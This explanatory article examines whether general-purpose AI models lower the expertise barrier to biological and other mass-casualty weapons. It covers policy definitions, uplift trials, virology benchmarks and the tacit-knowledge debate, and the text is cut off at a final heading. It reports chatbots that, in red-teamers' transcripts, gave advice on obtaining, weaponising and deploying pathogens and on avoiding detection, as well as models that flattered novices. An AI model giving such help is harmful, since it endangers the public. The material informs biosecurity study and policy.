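# Dual-use AI and the expertise barrier to dangerous weapons: evidence and policy

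## Dual use and the expertise barrier in weapons policy

A technology or finding is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A nuclear reactor can supply electricity or material for a bomb, and a study of how a virus spreads may help a vaccine maker or an attacker. Officials have long used the term for exported goods and laboratory research. In 2023 the US government extended it to artificial intelligence, particularly general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Developers train general-purpose models on broad data, and people use them for many tasks.

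The worry is that an AI model that helps a student with biology homework may also help someone without training work towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Such weapons have always required skills that few people have, and this expertise barrier has helped keep them rare. Researchers disagree about whether AI models lower the barrier and about what to do if they do. The options include restricting what developers train models on, restricting how they deploy them, or leaving the models alone and putting safeguards elsewhere.

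### Goods and research

In trade law, "dual use" describes items that cross borders. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, as summarised by EUR-Lex, covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Control works mainly through a list. An exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item out of the EU, and must tell the authorities who will use it and for what. Unlisted items also need authorisation if the buyer intends them, even in part, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The lists also cover a lot of harmless trade, such as software for self-driving cars (SIPRI, 2021).

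In science policy the term describes knowledge. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, trace the concern to the arrival of recombinant DNA technology in the early 1970s. The 2012 US definition, reproduced in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), covers life sciences research whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition, since almost any biology could eventually contribute to harm, and the policy was limited to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) similarly treats research as "of concern" if someone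 could easily turn it to harm "with no, or only minor, modification".

Scientists often have to judge whether their work could be misused before the results exist, but they may not recognise that potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier framework in July 2026 and uses a risk assessment instead of a list. It applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent, including one they designed on a computer. The prohibition does not cover purely computational work, such as building a biological model, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern.

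A language model partly fits each of the two meanings. A company can sell or ship it like any other software, but the concern is the knowledge in it. Export officials ask who the end-user is, which is hard to answer for a chatbot with millions of users. Research reviewers assess one project at a time, while a model draws on a large share of all published science.

### What weapons control guards

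Governments can try to keep people from making a weapon by guarding the materials, watching or limiting the people with the necessary skills, or restricting the information. How much each approach helps depends on the weapon.

Nuclear controls rely on restricting materials, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and producing them takes large, costly plants that are hard to hide, so inspectors can count and guard the material. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, but even a person with excellent instructions can't build a bomb without fissile material.

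Biology has no such bottleneck. Pathogens occur in nature and reproduce, and much of the equipment for studying them is common in hospitals and universities. Some material controls exist, such as the requirement that every US entity that possesses, uses or transfers an agent on the federal "select agent" list must register, regardless of who funds the work (Batalis, *Anticipating Biological Risk*, 2024). But protection depends more on the skill required. In *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that terrorists and other non-state groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, and attributes this to the complexity of building and handling such weapons. Chemical and radiological weapons fall between these cases, with controls on particular ingredients and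 sources providing part of the protection. AI's effect on the expertise barrier therefore matters most in biology, where protection depends most on that barrier.

Restricting information is the weakest of the three in biology, because science depends on publication. Batalis points out that scientists write papers so that others can repeat the work, and that much of what a chatbot offers is already available without one. Batalis also divides the path to biological harm into two phases, planning and design, then physical execution. A chatbot can contribute directly to planning, but it can affect execution only by advising the person doing the lab work. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far such advice can replace tacit knowledge, the know-how people normally pick up by practice.

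### How developers make and supply a language model

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers in two main stages.

1. **Pretraining.** The developer gathers an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the weights so that the errors shrink. Nobody has to label the data, since the text itself supplies the right answer; this is what engineers mean by self-supervision. To predict the next line of a biology paper well, a model has to absorb some biology. That knowledge ends up spread across billions of numbers, so there is no entry for a given topic that an engineer could simply look up and delete.
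2. **Fine-tuning.** The developer then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, to make it follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests.

Paul Scharre, commenting in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of modifying it later at a few hundred dollars. Anyone who has the weights can therefore afford to train away the model's refusals.

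Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and send users only its answers. They can then screen requests and answers, check who their customers are, close accounts and fix mistakes quickly. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *Glossary* from the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied such releases, distinguishes between pretrained weights, weights saved at points during training, and fine-tuned weights. The distinction matters because a developer who publishes pretrained weights usually publishes a model that has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

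Policy can affect this process at two points. The first is the training data, from which developers can remove material before pretraining so that the model is never trained on it. The second is deployment, which includes the decision whether to release the weights and the filters and account checks a company can run while it keeps them.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Its definition covers both a model's technical characteristics and the danger it could pose.

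The technical half of the definition starts with a model "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision", which is a fair description of pretraining. The model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". This excludes any smaller model, however capable, and NTIA remarks that AI researchers commonly use "foundation model" without a size requirement. The model must also apply "across a wide range of contexts". A biological AI model, trained on protein or genome sequences for prediction or design, would normally fail both this requirement and the one for broad data. The order covered such models through a separate reporting requirement with a much lower computing threshold.

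The other half is whether the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Scharre says the clause on modification is there because fine-tuning is cheap. If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, testing the model with its refusals intact reveals little about what the weights can do.

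The order gives three examples of dangerous tasks, and the words "such as by" leave the list open. Two are powerful automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. The third is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. This clause is broad, because substantial help with any one of those four activities would qualify. It is also vague, because the order does not quantify "substantially", define "non-experts" or name a baseline. It is therefore unclear whether the barrier has to be lower than it was with a search engine, a good library or the previous year's model. Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" at the time, but noted early signs of the abilities in the best models.

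The definition closes with a rule that models meet it "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". A company could therefore have a dual-use foundation model even if its chatbot refused every question about weapons. Together with the words on modification, the rule bases the legal category on what the weights can do, regardless of how the finished product behaves. That seems appropriate for a model whose weights might leak or that the developer means to publish, but less obviously so for one that people outside the company can only ever reach through the safeguards.

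President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its June 2026 successor selects advanced models by their cyber capabilities. Like the revoked order, it treats these models as potential dual-use tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers can still use the older order's phrase about non-experts to put the CBRN question in a form they can try to measure.

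### Measuring uplift

These trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it. Most of them, including Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), use internet access without AI as the baseline. That baseline is becoming a little artificial because Google's ordinary results page now has an AI summary at the top. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their control group to a plain version without it.

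Uplift can be measured as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, or as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share of people who succeed with the internet alone and *p*₁ is the share who succeed with AI as well. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. If 2 people in 1,000 succeed at a hard task without AI and 10 in 1,000 succeed with it, the ratio of 5 sounds alarming, but the difference is 0.8 percentage points and 990 people still fail. If success at an easier task rises from 400 in 1,000 to 600, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 percentage points. The starting point also limits how high the ratio can go. If half of the people succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2.

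Real trials show the same pattern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The table shows two of their results next to the invented ones.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hard task | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.0 | +0.8 points |
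| Invented easier task | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | +20 points |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues, one basic skill | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 points |

Only nine participants completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success with AI to success without it is therefore wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes both a large hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. One or two more or fewer successes would change the ratio substantially but barely change the difference in success rates. Zhang and colleagues, who tested written and computer-based problems, report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That ratio measures accuracy in answering questions and should not be used to estimate the effect of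 AI on the chance of completing a laboratory procedure, or vice versa.

Both the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ and their ratio matter to a government. If *N* people make an attempt, the expected number of extra successes is *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), which comes to 0.4 for 50 people trying the invented hard task. The difference is the natural measure here, and it makes a large ratio on a tiny base look less frightening. The ratio is useful for updating an existing risk estimate. An analyst who puts the yearly risk of a successful attack by untrained people at 1 in 1,000, and who accepts an uplift ratio of 5, should raise that estimate to about 1 in 200 if the number of people trying stays the same. For an event that could kill very large numbers of people, that is a serious change, even though nearly everyone who tries still fails.

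A long task succeeds only if every stage does, so small gains at each stage compound. If a task has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, or 1.2 times as high, the overall chance rises to about 8%, or about 2.5 times as high. But if one stage has a 2% chance of success and AI does not improve it, the overall chance cannot exceed 2%, however much AI helps with the other four. Much of the argument over the expertise barrier is about which of these two cases is closer to real laboratory work.

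### Helping novices and helping experts

The order's CBRN clause concerned non-experts, as do most uplift trials. Novice uplift means enabling a person without training to do something that specialists can already do. It increases the number of people who could succeed but leaves the worst harm they could cause roughly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had little laboratory experience, but half came from biological fields, so the results may not fully apply to people who have never studied biology.

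Expert uplift lets people who already have the skills do something that nobody could do before. The possible harm grows, though the number of capable people may hardly change. CNAS regarded faster acquisition of biological agents by non-state groups as the most pressing concern, though it judged the help from AI in 2024 to be marginal. It described new abilities for advanced actors, such as states, as speculative and said they faced technical obstacles that scientists might never overcome.

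Novice and expert studies also differ in what they can measure. A novice study can compare novices using AI with experts. Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four sets of questions, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. An expert study has no such reference point. If nobody could do the task before, *p*₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so researchers have only the difference and must rely heavily on judgement to decide whether the new result is dangerous.

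Beginners and specialists also tend to benefit from different tools. A chatbot that explains and troubleshoots is the obvious aid for a beginner, while a biological AI model that proposes new protein sequences is of little use to someone who cannot interpret or test them. The division isn't strict, since a language model can also speed up a specialist's work and might one day help a beginner operate a specialist tool. Still, a rule written for one kind of uplift can easily miss the other. For example, removing virology papers from a chatbot's training data would not affect a separate model trained on viral genomes.

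## The case that general-purpose models lower the barrier

The argument for novice uplift starts from the expertise barrier. In an NPR report by Riddle (2026), the bioengineer Drew Endy says this barrier makes biology hard to weaponise. If he is right, a technology that makes biological understanding easy to acquire is a reason to worry.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that people could misuse its most capable models' biology skills to create dangerous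 weapons. These opinions don't measure the risk, so the case depends on the reasoning behind them and the evidence for that reasoning.

### The argument, step by step

Much of what an attacker would need to know is public, but it is spread over many papers that specialists wrote for each other. A beginner doesn't know which papers matter, what terms to search for or which of two conflicting methods to trust. A language model was trained on much of this literature and can combine the relevant parts in one reply. People who think models lower the barrier mostly accept the common objection that chatbots only repeat what is on the internet, but they say that finding, selecting and understanding the material was a large part of the expertise.

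A model also answers follow-up questions, whereas a reader who gets stuck on a paper has to find another paper or a person willing to explain it. Sometimes the model adds things the user didn't know to ask about. In the New York Times investigation *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

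Another step is diagnosing errors. Experiments fail frequently, often for reasons that no published method mentions, and a trained scientist usually asks a more experienced colleague for help. If a model can suggest the likely cause from a description of the failed experiment, it provides some of the same help. This step is the most important and also the most disputed, because it depends on tacit knowledge.

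Finally, a model can explain the same point to a schoolchild or a postdoctoral researcher, in many languages, and take into account what the person has already tried. It can also cover several fields. A complex biological project normally takes a team because no one person has all the skills, but someone trained in one relevant field might use a model to fill in the others.

On this view, more people could attempt what once needed a trained team. Dozens of experts told The New York Times that AI is one of several recent advances that have enlarged the pool of people who could cause harm. The others include the sale of synthetic DNA and the growth of private laboratories that do outsourced work, and a chatbot can help someone coordinate all of them.

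Most experts still consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, according to the same investigation, but an effective weapon could kill millions of people. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", citing its destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against it. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond its release site, so a group's small size does not limit the harm it can do. On this view, even a small increase in the number of people able to make a biological weapon matters.

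### An example with invented figures

A simple formula separates the parts of the argument:

expected successes = people with intent × share able to try × chance of success

Suppose that over ten years 1,000 people want to carry out a mass attack with a pathogen. Without AI, 1% of them know enough to make a serious attempt, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected successes. The figures here and in the table are invented.

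| Invented case | People with intent | Share able to try | Average chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI adds 40 people, as capable as the first ten | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| AI adds 40 people, a quarter as capable | 1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| AI adds 40 people, who always fail | 1,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| AI adds nobody but helps the first ten | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |

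The argument about novices is mainly that AI increases the share of people with intent who are able to try. It doesn't depend on AI making anyone more hostile, so the number of people with intent stays the same. The average chance of success could rise or fall, because AI may help everyone who tries but also brings in people who are less skilled than those who would have tried anyway.

In the third row, expected successes double even though the average attempt is less than half as likely to succeed as it was without AI. The original ten people are as capable as before and still contribute 0.1. The 40 newcomers each have a 0.25% chance, which adds another 0.1. Risk can therefore rise even if AI-assisted amateurs nearly always fail. The argument about novices fails if, as in the fourth row, some obstacle stops all the newcomers however good their advice is. The last row has the same total as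 the third without any novices, and several of the experts quoted below are more worried about that case.

The possible harm then multiplies any remaining difference. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people on average, an extra 0.1 expected successes would mean 10,000 expected deaths over the decade. For a crime that kills one person, the same increase would mean 0.1 expected deaths, and few governments would regulate a technology over that. But nobody knows the true value of any of the three factors. With such a large multiplier, a slightly different guess about a tiny probability can make almost any precaution look justified or pointless. The formula helps identify what researchers need to measure, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

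### Scores on biology benchmarks

Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The best known on this topic is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an independent group that evaluates models for biological risk. According to SecureBio, the test's 322 questions cover practical laboratory virology, particularly troubleshooting, and many include images. The test concentrates on dual-use methods and leaves out overtly hazardous material. It therefore tests the error-diagnosing step in the argument, though only through questions rather than laboratory work.

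In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct one and no incorrect ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing earns very little. Expert virologists average about 22%, even though they usually answer only questions in their own specialties.

Models have outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) since at least 2025. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold across those releases, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which scored 52% on the full test and beat every expert who had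 taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports about 54% for OpenAI's next model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

Open-weight models are close behind leading closed models on most of these tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. The table shows its results beside scores for leading closed models on SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

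| Benchmark | Subject | Human reference | Leading closed model, 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 22% | 59% (Mythos 5) | 56% (GLM-5.2, text only) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of concern | 31% | 65% (GPT-5.5) | 61% (Beam) |
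| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that few specialists have | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 48% (Kimi K3) |

Small gaps in the table mean little because the evaluators used different versions of some tests and the human references are approximate. When Anthropic updated its VCT software, Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59% while another of its models, Opus 5, fell from 59% to 55%. The gap between models and experts is much too large for such details to explain. World-Class Biology is the only test on which open-weight models clearly lag, and it is also the test furthest from what a beginner would need.

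These results are good evidence that models have the relevant knowledge and some evidence that they can diagnose errors. They are much weaker evidence that a novice could use that knowledge. Reflection AI notes that the VCT does not directly assess laboratory execution, or whether a model's help improves a user's experimental performance. Test questions also describe the problem clearly, and noticing and describing a problem is often the hard part for a beginner. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which studies novices in real laboratories, compares the benchmarks to a driver's manual, which a person can memorise without being able to drive.

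The model with the best VCT score still gets about two in five questions wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell which. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This is a problem for the argument, because the people who most need a model in place of a colleague are the least able to notice its mistakes.

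SecureBio and Anthropic ran some of their tests with safeguards switched off. This makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but the scores don't measure what an ordinary customer would get from it.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have tried to make this kind of testing more informative. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had models write protocols for common laboratory techniques as well as answer questions. A protocol is closer to what a user would ask for, though the graders were still judging text. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful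 information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk, so a model's average score can hide where it has improved.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the methods behind many other evaluations are opaque, perhaps because publishing the details could spread dangerous information. Outsiders must therefore largely trust the developer's interpretation. Based on its full set of tests, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the company's first threshold for chemical and biological risk, which covers help with known weapons.

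Anthropic also ran an exercise closer to real use. Five PhD-level biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The plant disease specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation on a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, which produced comparable answers. In one of its two scenarios, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to match the submissions, though no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

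This supports the idea that a model can fill gaps between specialties and so might replace part of a team. But the biologists in the crop exercise had doctorates, and no group worked without the model, so the claim that the task would have been impossible without it is only the participants' opinion.

### The April 2026 transcripts

Scientists gave the New York Times more than a dozen transcripts of conversations with chatbots for its investigation, including some with publicly available models. AI companies had recruited some of these scientists to look for dangerous behaviour in models before release. The chatbots discussed how to obtain biological material, turn it into a weapon and use it, and some suggested ways to avoid detection. One scientist asked a Google research tool for a full laboratory protocol and received an 8,000-word answer. The scientist found mistakes in it but thought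 it could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied several of the conversations. The New York Times said the chatbots in them combined scientific rigour with strategic reasoning. Esvelt wants companies to restrict more kinds of biological information to approved users.

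Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged the exchanges from Esvelt to be harmless and based on public information, and that its newest models would now refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the protocol. OpenAI said the example put to it did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act, and said that Anthropic refuses some harmless biology questions as a precaution. The companies have an interest in playing the transcripts down. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, disclosed the lawsuit in the article.

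The paper showed the transcripts to seven independent specialists in virology and biosecurity, who were divided about who would benefit. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could do the laboratory work but was concerned about AI in experienced hands. Kuhn and Palacios described a case similar to the last row of the invented table, where AI helps people who were already capable.

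The transcripts are strong evidence that safeguards failed in particular conversations, but they are limited evidence of uplift. There was no control group of similar people given the same goal and only a search engine, so there is no way to tell how much the chatbot added. The scientists also chose which conversations to share, and readers can't tell how many others ended in refusals or nonsense. Esvelt is an expert who knows which questions to ask and can recognise a useful answer, so his success in drawing out dangerous material doesn't show that a novice would get the same material or know what to do with it.

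### Laboratories run by AI

In the five-stage example from the previous section, a single stage that AI could not improve limited the chance of completing the whole task to 2%. Manual laboratory work is the obvious candidate for such a stage. If machines could do that work on instruction, a person could use AI's advice without having the manual skill to carry it out.

Early versions of such laboratories exist. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, which they described in *Nature* in 2026. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans the experiment, runs the instruments and adjusts the procedure as results come in. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a similar project by OpenAI and the biotechnology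 company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which a model designed a series of real experiments for an automated laboratory. Jason Kelly of Ginkgo, which has a commercial interest in the idea, said that one day anyone will be able to run an experiment using such robots.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) argues that automation can reduce the practical expertise and tacit knowledge that users need, which could make risky work as well as useful research more accessible. But AutoDNA still relied heavily on experts. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals. Turner notes that the paper does not establish that novices can do dangerous work or measure how much help they might get.

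AutoDNA is therefore better evidence about where the technology is heading than about the barrier in 2026. Its user can know less than a laboratory scientist only because other people have built their expertise into the system. A novice would also need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check both the customer and the proposed experiment. AutoDNA does not yet check the experiment for misuse. It simulates the instrument code before running it, which can catch errors such as a measurement scheduled before the sample has arrived, but Turner notes that screening for misuse would need a separate assessment of the experiment itself.

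## The case that expertise and materials still protect

AutoDNA works only because trained people built it, stock it and step in when it fails. Sceptics about novice uplift think most laboratory work depends on trained people in the same way. A chatbot supplies written information, but the groups that tried to make biological weapons in the past usually had plenty of that. They lacked practical skill and an organisation in which people could solve each other's problems.

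### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

People use "tacit knowledge" for everything from a steady hand to a scientist's hunches. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) distinguishes three kinds, and AI is unlikely to affect them equally.

Weak tacit knowledge is something a person could write down but usually hasn't. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives an example from physics. To measure the quality of a sapphire, Cold War physicists hung it from a greased thread. Soviet results were so good that Western scientists suspected fraud. The Soviet trick, which one sentence could have conveyed, was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. A visiting Russian showed it to British colleagues after the Soviet Union collapsed.

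Yet the British team needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet measurements, because too much or too little oil spoiled them. This part of the skill was somatic, meaning that it depended on physical practice. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed experienced laboratory biologists about such skills. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares a researcher's thumb on a pipette, a tool for moving precise amounts of liquid, to a guitarist's finger on a string. Beginners may read "gently" in a written method, but they learn how gentle to be by ruining samples.

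A team holds communal knowledge collectively. In a good restaurant kitchen, each cook knows when the others will be ready and who can fix a sauce that has gone wrong, so a rival who hires one of them gets only a fraction of what the kitchen can do.

Weak tacit knowledge is the kind most exposed to AI, since a model can pass on anything that somebody has written down. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that people call some knowledge tacit only because no human could hold so many scattered facts without years of experience, whereas a model can. Models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test support his view. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014, before chatbots, that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The sceptics' case therefore rests mostly on somatic and communal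 tacit knowledge.

### What past weapons programmes lacked

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made the fullest version of that case in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The book draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. It covers the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (Adalja, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, 2015). It disputes the common assumption that acquiring materials is the decisive moment in a weapons programme.

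In the best-known example, a Soviet institute in Russia designed a biological weapon and sent extensive documentation and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, but adapting the process to local conditions took another three years, and the resulting product differed from the original. In the 1970s another Soviet institute recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American weapons program, who had nobody to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades.

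The way the Soviet and American programmes were organised slowed this learning. According to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to focus on "correct" procedure and even to fake results. The American programme had divided management, was repeatedly reorganised and was given low priority.

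Secrecy is especially damaging to a weapons programme. Covert programmes divide up the work so that no one can reveal much, but as a result the person who has solved a problem may never meet the person who needs the solution. Leaders also choose people for loyalty; South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one facility. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in small programmes as in large ones.

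Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion. Olvera says its staff included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says hardly anyone involved knew any biology. Both agree that the staff had no experience with the particular work they attempted. The biological attack that Olvera describes harmed nobody, but the cult killed 14 people with a chemical weapon in 1995.

Kathleen Vogel, who worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the interviews, reached similar conclusions from civilian science. One of Vogel's cases was the laboratory synthesis of a virus in 2002, which depended on a preparation step that some members of the laboratory did better than others, although many people took the synthesis as proof that anyone could now do such work. A Belgian researcher spent a year at the laboratory and learned the step, but could not repeat it after returning home. In a 2013 talk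 that Patel summarised, Vogel said that threat analysts count only the knowledge people can write down. However, Vogel had warned in *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were too crude to base specific policies on.

This history is strong evidence that information, money and even first-rate scientists do not bring quick success, but it is weaker evidence about a small group with a chatbot. Only a handful of cases exist, all from the twentieth century, and the states among them wanted military arsenals, which a group planning a single attack would not need. The Soviet programme, though wasteful, eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, so the barrier delayed a determined state without stopping it. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the programmes happened to have bad managers, and the interviewer on Hear This Idea worried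 that the next group might have a better one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy pushes any covert leader to choose loyal people over competent ones. That is persuasive for teams, but if AI let a plot proceed with fewer people, they would have less need to divide the work.

### What a chatbot's advice leaves out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Even detailed, flawless instructions from a model would not give anyone the manual skill to follow them. Equipment and conditions differ between laboratories, so the user has to adapt any method, and an untrained user can't tell a sound suggestion from a wrong one. Designing an agent is also only an early stage, and every later stage needs different skills.

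On this view, controls on materials work partly by exposing gaps in knowledge. Export controls force a covert programme to buy from scattered suppliers, and its staff may not be able to solve the problems that mismatched equipment creates. Iraq and Libya both obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates, because nobody knew how to use them and some parts were missing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to strengthen export controls and inspections, and to study how working scientists use AI before regulating it.

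The weak point in this argument is that it treats a model's output much like a document, when a chatbot can also respond to a user who reports that something has gone wrong. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could ever capture the skill of judging whether cells look healthy. That doubt is hard to maintain now that models outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions, many of which include images. The point about errors is better supported. Transformer reported that, in company tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, AI generally helped experts work faster but confused novices through flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement, though newer models may do this less.

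### How quickly a beginner can learn

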